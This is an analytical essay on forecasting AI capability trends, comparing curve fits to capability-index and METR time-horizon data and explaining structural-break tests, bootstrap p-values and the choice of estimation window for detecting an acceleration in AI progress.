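| Curve | Typical miss on the seven values | Forecast for June 2027 | Forecast for June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2.7 | 174 | 201 |
| Two lines, split after June 2024 | 0.8 | 175 | 202 |
| Quadratic | 2.2 | 184 | 237 |
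| Exponential | 2.2 | 185 | 248 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.3 | 185 | 263 |

The quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves fit almost equally well, and their forecasts for 2027 agree to within about a point. By 2029 the forecasts are 26 points apart, and the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in mid-2033. An analyst could not determine from the seven values which curve to believe.

The two separate lines fit best, which is expected because they use four coefficients to fit seven points. The slope rises from 1.9 points per half-year in the first line to 6.7 in the second, yet their forecasts are almost the same as the single line's. This is because the single line has a slope of 6.6, averaged over a slow stretch, a jump and a fast stretch. So someone can accept that AI progress sped up in 2024 and still forecast nothing above a straight line. The forecast for 2029 depends on whether the speed-up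 was a single change or is still going on.

A closer fit to past values is a poor guide to forecast accuracy here. Suppose an analyst fits a line and a quadratic to the values up to December 2024, forecasts June 2025, and then repeats this for the next two half-years. The quadratic misses by 8.0 points on average and the line by 2.7, although the quadratic fits all seven values better. The jump in late 2024 makes the quadratic steepen, so it overshoots every time, while the line undershoots every time but by less. Epoch's accelerating curves did better than this quadratic because its datasets contain more models.

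### METR's doubling times

A simpler way to look for acceleration is to fit one line from different starting dates. METR (2026) did this in January with its enlarged task suite. The last column below extends each trend to the end of 2026 from the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about five hours.

| Models released from | Doubling time | Growth a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
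| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 21 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 42 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 115 hours |

All three rates come from the same series, and their forecasts differ by more than a factor of five after thirteen months. Fits with later starting dates follow recent progress more closely, but they include fewer models, so the noisiest measurements have more influence on the slope. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested in 2025 that growth had sped up, it relied on six data points.

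In January 2026, before METR published the table, Cotra made a forecast for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and put her 80th percentile at 40. In the table, starting the fit in 2023 gives a central estimate of about 40 hours, the same as her 80th percentile.

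*METR Time Horizons* instead uses a doubling time of 3.5 months for recent models but predicts a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the faster pace came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which companies could do quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets but cannot keep doing once it is a large part. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months rather than every seven would leave the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, and it would stay about ten times longer after growth returned to the old rate.

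METR's measurements changed when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

The correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, but it has little effect on the trend. If a 20% cut applied only to the newest models, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to roughly 93 days and barely change the long-run estimate. The choice between 2023 and 2024 as a starting date makes ten times as much difference.

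Errors in single measurements are much larger. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The horizon rose from about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of about three months. At the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, five hours, the doubling time would be eight months, and at the upper end, 66 hours, it would be six weeks.

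Some readers have looked for firmer ground in the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that it seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly, and return to its earlier slope after o3. On that chart, Opus 4.6 was close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. METR's fitted curve shows how the two horizons are related:

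80% horizon = 50% horizon × e^(−1.39/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when β is 0.6. The two can therefore grow at different rates only if β changes from model to model, and β is hard to estimate when a model has few failures on short tasks and few attempts at long ones. A METR research note from March 2026 tests using the same β for every model, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this usually predicts unseen results better. But a shared β keeps the ratio between the horizons constant, so both must show the same trend. The apparent slowdown at 80% may be due to noise in β, as some of the commenters suspected.

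METR's November 2026 update was meant to extend the range of the measurements. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities kept improving exponentially on the new, longer tasks, though models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than such trends imply. That would limit what the trend can predict, but the trend on METR's tasks could still be right.

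### Exponential, or faster?

Jonas Moss claims in the title of a February 2026 post that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories". Nguyen and Fithian list the post among the statistical critiques. A small calculation makes the claim plausible. Two different paths can start at GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023 and reach Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025. On one, the horizon doubles every 158 days. On the other, the first doubling takes 205 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

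Between those dates, the paths are never more than about 40% apart. METR's change of task suite alone moved its estimates for individual models by 35 to 57%, so a few measurements could easily fail to separate them. Afterwards they diverge quickly:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 29 hours | 144 hours | About 4 working months |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 114 hours | About 11 working years | Infinite |

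One intermediate model, OpenAI's o1, had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. For that date, the path with a constant doubling time predicts 64 minutes and the accelerating path predicts 45. A slow trend followed by a faster one, as in Epoch's reasoning split, could also produce 40 minutes. The data favour some acceleration since 2023 over none, but they don't show that it will continue.

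METR's researchers agree that the recent data are too noisy to settle the shape of the curve. Cotra writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because estimates for the latest models are much noisier than those of 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

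Evidence about what causes acceleration may help forecasters more than fitting another curve. If the process feeds on itself, as when AI systems speed up AI research, there is reason to expect acceleration to continue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied this at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

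The comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this looks like a further acceleration. However, the measure is one company's index of easily checked tasks. An earlier figure from Anthropic, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7 instead of 1.9. METR warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

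### The S-curve hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau as strongly as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to fifteen record-setting models and put its inflection point, where growth in the time horizon, in minutes per year, starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had also considered an S-curve, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

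They also proposed a more detailed model, in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning ability multiply:

horizon = γ_1 × base × (1 + γ_2 × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the preferred version, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

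The model is based on the idea that a series of technologies, each with its own plateau, can look like steady exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. With three S-curves multiplied together, the growth rate starts at three times that of a single curve, falls to twice that rate after the first inflection point, then to the single-curve rate, and finally to zero. In that simplified version the growth rate can only fall, whereas the measured doubling time got shorter. Growth can speed up in the fitted model because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning model.

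The evidence for the S-curves is their fit to the data used to estimate them. Ge and colleagues score each curve by its mean squared error, whose square root gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 23 minutes |
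| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 54 minutes |

This score depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. Overestimating GPT-2's two seconds a hundredfold adds about 11 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% adds 190. METR's line was bound to score worse than the single S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve to minimise this error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, where a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours.

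The last row shows that the scores depend on the fitting method as much as on the shape of the curve. With γ_2 close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 18 minutes. Its error was 54 minutes because its parameters came from a different procedure, which fits success or failure on individual tasks. Since the fitting method alone can triple an exponential's error, the comparison provides little evidence about whether an exponential is the right shape.

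Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, note that their models have more parameters, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them. The narrower claim, that the forecasts are fragile, holds up. Fifteen points don't determine where the inflection point is if one team can use them to put it in the distant future and another to put it in the recent past.

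The single S-curve does badly on later measurements, which are a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 measured 138 minutes two months after this curve's inflection point, and the fit's total error is small enough that the curve can be at most about 20 minutes higher there. Its ceiling must therefore be below twice 158 minutes, or 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which the sample leaves out, already measured 4 hours 50 minutes on the old task suite, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with Rein. Opus 4.6 then measured 12 hours on the new suite. The new suite raised GPT-5's score by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about eight hours. Opus 4.6's wide interval leaves some room for doubt, but in May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

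The version with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to reject. Both curves are at or past their halfway points by June 2026, so the horizon can rise by less than a factor of four after that. The model agrees with METR's long-run trend until July 2026, when the trend would be at roughly 10 hours on Cotra's figures. Mythos Preview was already above that in May, so both the model and METR's trend were too low before the model's plateau began. These early errors therefore don't show which shape is right.

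Developments since July count against an immediate plateau. METR's November update still found exponential progress on some capabilities, and METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress at Anthropic, though with little confidence. Neither measurement is a clean test, because one uses new tasks and the other uses a different index. If horizons keep doubling every four months or so, they will pass the model's limit of less than two doublings by about February 2027.

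### Equal multiples and equal steps

All of these arguments treat a doubling of the time horizon as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and let the data determine its shape:

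log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × f(log of human time)

The same function f converts human time into difficulty for all the AIs. It is close to a straight line, apart from the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned earlier.

A second model uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, to give every task its own difficulty. The time a human needs for a task predicts its difficulty only on average, so two ten-minute tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for the similarity of results from repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, an AI would have had the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated attempts add much less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

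Nguyen and Fithian scored their models on tasks held out of the fit. They kept related tasks together so that no model was tested on a near-copy of a task used to fit it. Both models beat the baseline, METR's variant with a shared β, on all twelve scores. Most of the gain came from AIs of around GPT-4's time, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave nearly the same curves.

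A flat region can bend a chart even when underlying progress is steady. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's ability rises by one unit every six months, and that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. Getting from 2 minutes to 30 takes almost four doublings. At one unit of difficulty per doubling, this would take nearly two years, but here it takes less than five months. An analyst would see progress speed up and then slow down.

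Nguyen and Fithian's results do not support the conclusion that the acceleration in METR's chart is an artifact of this kind. Their estimates of the AIs' abilities, when put on METR's scale, were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. Because METR's method forces a straight line through the flat region, its published horizons behave more like measures of ability than like true task lengths. Equal steps on METR's chart are therefore close to equal steps in estimated ability, and any bend in one series appears in the other. The corrected horizons need the most careful reading, because a move from 4 minutes to 15 reflects very little improvement.

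Equal steps on the ability scale are equal changes in the log-odds of success on a particular set of tasks. Another set could space the same AIs differently, so the objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* applies here too. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by predicting something concrete, such as the success rate on tasks that take a person four hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting such rates alongside the horizons.

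Errors in the human times have a similar effect, which depends on whether they are uniform. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people in its professional network, whom it paid by the hour. If this doubled every measured time, it would double all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. If it inflated the times for only the longest tasks, recent growth would look too fast. Leaked answers are also likely to have uneven effects. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families in one large part of the old suite, and 11 of those 35 had published solutions.

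The longer tasks in METR's November update make the conversion from human time to difficulty less certain. Nguyen and Fithian have data only up to about 30 hours of human work, and they see no reason why the roughly straight-line relationship should continue beyond that. METR earlier found that human time poorly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks, so the relationship may not hold for new kinds of work. Time horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability if multi-day tasks are barely harder for an AI than one-day tasks, or level off while models keep improving if multi-day tasks are much harder.

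## Detecting a change in trend, and forecasting after one

Two straight lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because the two lines can be identical. So the good fit of Epoch's split between reasoning models and other models doesn't establish that the trend changed. A test for a structural break measures how much the extra line improves the fit and how often chance alone would produce an improvement that large.

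### A break at a known date

The simplest test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a date from the analyst. It compares one line through the whole series with separate lines before and after that date:

F = [(R_1 − R_2) / k] / [R_2 / (n − 2k)]

R_1 is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and R_2 is the sum around the two lines. Each line has k coefficients (here 2, a level and a slope), and n is the number of points. F is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, divided by the remaining noise variance. If the trend has no break, F is usually around 1.

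Fitting one line to the seven half-yearly ECI values leaves a residual sum of squares of R_1 = 51.8. Fitting two lines, split after June 2024, reduces it to R_2 = 4.5, so F is 15.8. With seven points and no change in trend, F would exceed 9.55 only 5% of the time and 15.8 only about 2.5% of the time.

That 2.5% is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who splits the series at September 2024 because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month is still relying on the data indirectly, since people regard that release as a turning point partly because scores rose so much afterwards.

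### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the date of a change in advance, so they run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F, known as sup-F. Testing more dates makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will look significant 40% of the time even if the trend never changed. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the false alarm rate for ten of them is lower, but still well above 5%.

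In the half-yearly series, requiring at least three points per line leaves only two possible splits, with F values of 15.8 and 0.4. Even so, trying both roughly doubles the probability of a false alarm, from 2.5% to 5%, which makes a fairly clear result borderline.

In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F behaves in long series. Anatolyev explains that researchers typically use critical values that Andrews tabulated from large simulations, which depend on the test level, the number of coefficients and how much data is excluded at each end. With two coefficients and 15% of the data excluded at each end, the 5% critical value of F is 3.0 when the date of the change is known and about 5.9 when it has to be searched for. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, reported that his values for eight coefficients had been too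 small, so a test at the 5% level gave false alarms 8.4% of the time.

The tables are a poor guide for AI data. They assume long series and explanatory variables without a trend, but the explanatory variable here is the date itself. *Testing Parameter Stability* identifies two further problems, strong dependence on past values and noise that changes in size. AI data have the second problem, since GPT-4's 90% interval on the ECI is about nine points wide and GPT-5.2 Pro's is about four.

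The alternative is to generate critical values from the series itself with a bootstrap:

1. Fit a single line, as if there were no break.
2. Make thousands of artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals back to the line.
3. Run the whole search on each artificial series and record its largest F.
4. Count how often these match or exceed the largest F in the real data. That share is the p-value.

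*Testing Parameter Stability* recommends a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its own date and multiplies it by a random number, such as 1 or −1. Noisy periods then stay noisy in the artificial series.

### A search with 17 models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the ordinary bootstrap on a series not much longer than the ECI frontier. The paper measured how well AI models choose experiments. A model designs experiments for eight machine-learning research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computation the best human expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computation the model needed, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needed half as much.

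Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and tested for a change in trend at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest F-statistic was 26.5, at GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand of their 3,000 artificial series produced an F-statistic that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after it.

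General capability was also rising over this period, so they repeated the search with the ECI in place of the date. The break appeared at the same model, with an F of 14.5 and a p-value of 0.003. Before GPT-5.2, each doubling of the multiplier went with a rise of 15.7 ECI points, compared with only 4.6 afterwards. Faster general progress, as measured by the ECI, therefore doesn't explain the result. The change was more specific to choosing experiments, or to these eight tasks.

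They also scored the quality of each model's final result regardless of how much computation it used. The largest F for this measure was 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so they kept a single trend. If they had treated the date of the change as known in advance, the standard formula would have given a p-value of 0.008, and they would have reported a second acceleration. Most of the difference between the two p-values comes from the search over dates, and some comes from the bootstrap's use of the actual residuals instead of a normal distribution.

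The break in the compute multiplier is well supported, but its date is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times, and the break fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples. In another 20% it fell on GPT-5.4, three months later. Dropping the two newest models left a significant break in 82% of samples, so the evidence for a break doesn't depend on them.

The test rejects a single straight line, but it would also do so if the trend were a smooth upward curve. Finding a break this way is therefore evidence that growth sped up, but much weaker evidence that it sped up on a particular day.

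### When a break looks like a unit root

A break also biases the unit-root tests that automatic selection relies on toward finding a unit root, which would mean that shocks to the series are permanent. Economists had concluded that most long American economic series had unit roots. Pierre Perron's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) re-examined 14 of these series, allowing for a single break at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, and rejected a unit root in 11 of them.

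The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 shows how this happens. Its slope changes from 1 to 2, and it contains no random shocks. A single straight line fitted to it runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so neighbouring deviations from the line tend to have the same sign. Using each deviation to predict the next gives a carry-over of 0.48. Extending the pattern to 41 points, with the break in the middle, raises the carry-over to 0.985, which a test could hardly distinguish from the value of 1 that a unit root would give.

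Automatic selection will then difference the series, which turns the change of slope into a change in the average step. ARIMA with a constant allows for only one average step, so it treats the change as noise. On the half-yearly ECI, the average step rose from 1.9 points to 8.1 after June 2024, and this rise accounts for 57% of the variance that the random walk with drift treats as random shocks. This is a large part of why the forecast interval for June 2027 was so wide. The quarterly series fared worse, because the KPSS test indicated a second difference. A model with d = 2 assumes that the slope changes every quarter, when it may have changed once in three years.

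Perron picked his break dates, 1929 and 1973, with hindsight, which is the weakness described above. When Zivot and Andrews (1992) estimated the break date from the data and raised the critical values to account for this, they could no longer reject a unit root in several of the series where he had. With seven or fourteen points, there is little hope of telling whether a series has a unit root, a break or both.

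### Accelerations planted in synthetic data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a real acceleration could be detected, using artificial data for which they knew the true trend. In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years. Capability rises at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and then faster. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are discarded.

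Ho and colleagues then estimated capability from the scores alone, as they do for real models. They fitted a line with one break to the frontier, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. When noise was moderate and the acceleration applied to every model, they detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months.

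Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method caught a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The method detected accelerations quickly, but it also produced many false alarms. On data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and from 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. So some of the quick detections after a real acceleration would have occurred even without one.

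Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a real acceleration in a given period and that the method never misses one. An alarm would then be right only 23% of the time:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.23

Ho and colleagues sensibly conclude that the method can flag periods for a closer look but should be used alongside other evidence. They call the method fairly ad hoc and suggest borrowing better ones from time-series research.

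The study measures success mainly by the delay before detection, though misses also matter. A fixed threshold makes some misses unavoidable. If the true slope ratio is exactly at the threshold of 2, the estimate will fall below it about half the time, however much data there is.

Detection would probably take longer on real data. In the example settings, models scatter around the trend by 0.05 units, or roughly 1.2 ECI points. In April 2024, real releases ranged from CodeQwen1.5-7B at 94 points to GPT-4 Turbo at 128. Most models are far below the frontier and contribute little to estimating its slope.

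### The break of April 2024

On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so the slopes are about 8 and 16 points a year.

Epoch AI got nearly the same answer from 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and required the two trend lines to meet at the break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration, though the exact ratio is 1.85. The two studies share most of their benchmark data and much of their method, so their agreement adds little evidence.

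The statistical case is weaker than the headline suggests. Epoch compared the models by AIC, which was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two. AICc is the better choice with only 17 data points, and it cuts the two-line model's lead from 5.2 to 1.6, which is nearly a tie. Both scores also penalize the break date as if it were an ordinary coefficient, but searching through 5,000 dates allows more overfitting than fitting one coefficient does.

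Epoch's bootstrap resamples the real models to show how much the estimates vary, and it gives a slope ratio between 1.3 and 3.1 and a break between March 2023 and August 2024. Because it doesn't use artificial data without a break, it can't show how often a search would find a ratio of 1.85 in a series with a constant slope. The simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest this could happen quite often, since the ratio passed their threshold in 38% of series without any acceleration.

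Later data are a better check. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December 2025 with 155.1 points. Growth at the old rate would have taken the frontier to 159.2 by 9 June 2026, and growth at the new rate to 162.7. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on that day, with a 90% interval that starts at 159.3, so a return to the old rate now looks unlikely. But a single line with an intermediate slope would have predicted this score almost as well as the faster line, so half a year of new data doesn't prove there was a break.

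The size of the speed-up depends on which period counts as "before". Using the ECI as it stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, a ratio of about 2.2. The half-yearly values start in June 2023, just after GPT-4, and include the slow year that followed it. Splitting them after June 2024 gives a ratio of 3.5. Epoch's earlier series starts in 2021 and includes the large gains up to GPT-4, so its "before" rate is higher and its ratio lower. Estimates of the time horizon's acceleration vary similarly. Epoch estimated a 40% acceleration in October 2024, while METR first suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, which is an acceleration of 75%.

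Epoch's April date for the break is compatible with a sudden gain from reasoning models in September, even though the first of them were released after the whole of Epoch's interval for the break. On the day of that release, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. If the two lines are extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet can't represent a jump, so it has to start the faster line months before the jump happened.

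### Jump, new slope, steady acceleration or new leader

A series can rise above its old trend for several reasons, which lead to very different forecasts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines these reasons for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index.

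Todd lists four possible explanations for the score. First, it could be a fluke, or a company that had lagged on the index could have caught up. Second, Anthropic could have increased its training compute by more than it can repeat, which would bring future progress forward only once. Third, AI could have learned general skills for long tasks, so that progress keeps accelerating. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that AI progress now speeds up further progress. Todd considers the first two the most plausible.

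The table shows why a single high score can't decide between such explanations. It assumes an old trend of 3.5 ECI points a quarter and a first reading 3.5 points above it. The other entries are how far each later reading should be above the old trend:

| What happened | 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky score | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-off jump | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
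| The slope doubled | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| The slope doubled and grows 25% a quarter | 3.5 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 |

These figures leave out noise. Epoch's 90% interval around its reasoning trend is about six points wide in the middle of the data, which implies that record-setting models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The change between two readings then has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. After two quarters, a jump and a doubled slope differ by only 3.5 points, about 1.5 times that standard deviation.

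To separate a jump from a new slope, an analyst has to estimate the slope from the later readings alone. With m quarterly readings, its standard error is

1.7 × √(12 / (m(m² − 1)))

The figures here are for an analyst who knows the date of the break and the old slope exactly. The change in slope would reach two standard errors three readings after the break if the slope doubled, four if it rose by 50%, and six if it rose by 25%. Even with that many readings, chance would keep the estimate below two standard errors for about 18% of doublings, 38% of 50% increases and 44% of 25% increases. Telling a new constant slope from a steadily rising one takes longer. Even if the slope rises very fast, by 25% of its original value each quarter, the analyst would need seven readings.

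Frequent releases help because they provide more data after a break. TasteVal has eleven models from the nine months after its break. The speed-up doesn't come only from the apparent jump between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, when TasteVal's multiplier more than doubled in 17 days. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced the trend lines before and after the break to meet, the later doubling time hardly changed.

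The frontier's slope can change because a different company takes the lead, even if no company's own rate of progress changes. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while another's scores 90 and gains 15. After a year the second company takes the lead, and the slope of the frontier triples although both companies are improving at the same rates as before. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose, combined growth rose from 3.2x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025. If the companies grew at exactly 3.5x and 10x, and Anthropic started with a tenth of the total, combined growth would be 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third. This effect doesn't fully explain growth in 2026, because Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised 81x in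 the first quarter, far above its earlier rate.

A change of leader does not explain the ECI break of 2024, because OpenAI's models alone gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 33 points in the 23 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 Pro. A change in the type of model contributed a little. Five of the 13 records set by reasoning models belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computation for each answer, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored only three points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5, a gain that takes two or three months at the current pace.

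Evidence from outside the series can answer some of these questions sooner than additional data points can. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model and therefore a one-off increase. To check for a feedback loop, Todd starts from an estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is too little to explain the gain. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their own productivity had risen fourfold, but Anthropic estimates that even this would less than double the pace of progress.

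Todd also said in advance that the test would be whether the next one or two big releases were above the ECI trend as well. The results in Epoch's September data are mixed. Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line in June, but July's two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were about two points below it. Anthropic's own index has risen faster since October 2025, so the result may depend on which benchmarks an index includes.

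### How much old data to keep

After a break, including older data biases the estimated slope toward the old trend, but using only newer data makes the estimate noisy because there are few points. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that it is often best to keep some data from before the break, even when the forecaster knows its date.

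The trade-off is simple for a random walk with drift. Suppose there are a steps before the break and b steps after it, each with standard deviation s, and the average step changed by δ. Averaging all the steps gives a bias of δa/(a + b) and a variance of s²/(a + b). Averaging only the new ones gives no bias and a variance of s²/b. Keeping all the old steps gives the smaller expected squared error when

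|δ| < s × √(1/a + 1/b)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated change. A forecaster should therefore ignore a break smaller than one standard error and use the whole series. On the half-yearly ECI, with two steps before the break and four after it, the threshold is 2.7 points and the estimated change is 6.2, so dropping the old steps looks right. But δ and s are estimates from six numbers, and someone who searches the data for a break will tend to overestimate δ.

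Michael Clements and David Hendry, who have studied forecast failures in economics since the 1990s, instead emphasise using models in differences. They argue that the worst failures come from shifts in the average level or growth of a series, after which a model that keeps returning to the old average repeats its error every period. A model in differences starts from the latest value, so it absorbs a jump as soon as it appears in the data.

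The rolling-origin tests on the half-yearly ECI agree well with this. In the forecasts made at the end of 2024, just after the jump, the random walk with drift missed by only 1.4 points and the trend line by 5.2. Neither method had predicted the jump. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend up to the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year.

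Starting the forecast from the latest value corrects the level but not the slope, because the drift still averages steps from before and after the break. A model with d = 2 would adapt to a new slope immediately, but its interval for June 2027 ran from 145 to 210. On a series this short, the added uncertainty outweighs the benefit of adapting faster.

### A narrower interval that isn't safer

The other option is to refit the random walk on recent steps only. The last three half-yearly steps, which exclude both the slow period and the jump of 12.67 in late 2024, were 4.84, 7.56 and 7.41 points. Their average is 6.60 and their standard deviation is 1.53. The forecast for June 2027 is therefore 162.48 + 2 × 6.60 = 175.7. The formula used for the full series gives a variance of 1.53² × (2 + 2²/3) = 7.8. With only three steps, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval runs from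 164 to 188.

That is about a third narrower than the interval from all six steps, and it looks like a reward for removing outdated data. The other possible windows show how little that means:

| Steps used | Average step | Standard deviation | Forecast for June 2027 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6.05 | 4.27 | 174.6 | 157 to 192 |
| Last five | 7.26 | 3.43 | 177.0 | 161 to 193 |
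| Last four | 8.12 | 3.28 | 178.7 | 161 to 197 |
| Last three | 6.60 | 1.53 | 175.7 | 164 to 188 |
| Last two | 7.49 | 0.11 | 177.5 | 175 to 180 |

The last two steps are almost equal, so the formula gives a forecast interval only five points wide, which is too narrow to believe from two numbers. The three-step window has a milder form of the same problem. Its interval is narrow mainly because the window just excludes the largest step in the series. Whoever chose the window could see that step, but the formula assumes the window was fixed before anyone saw the data.

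One could reasonably leave out the jump because reasoning models could only be introduced once, in which case 6.60 is the better estimate of normal progress. But jumps of some kind may be a regular part of how AI advances, in which case the step of 12.67 is among the most useful data in the series. The choice makes little difference for 2027, when the forecasts from the five windows are within about four points of each other. It matters more by June 2029, when they range from 199 to 211. Pesaran and Timmermann's suggestions include averaging the forecasts from several windows, which at least keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary choice. The average for June 2027 is 176.7.

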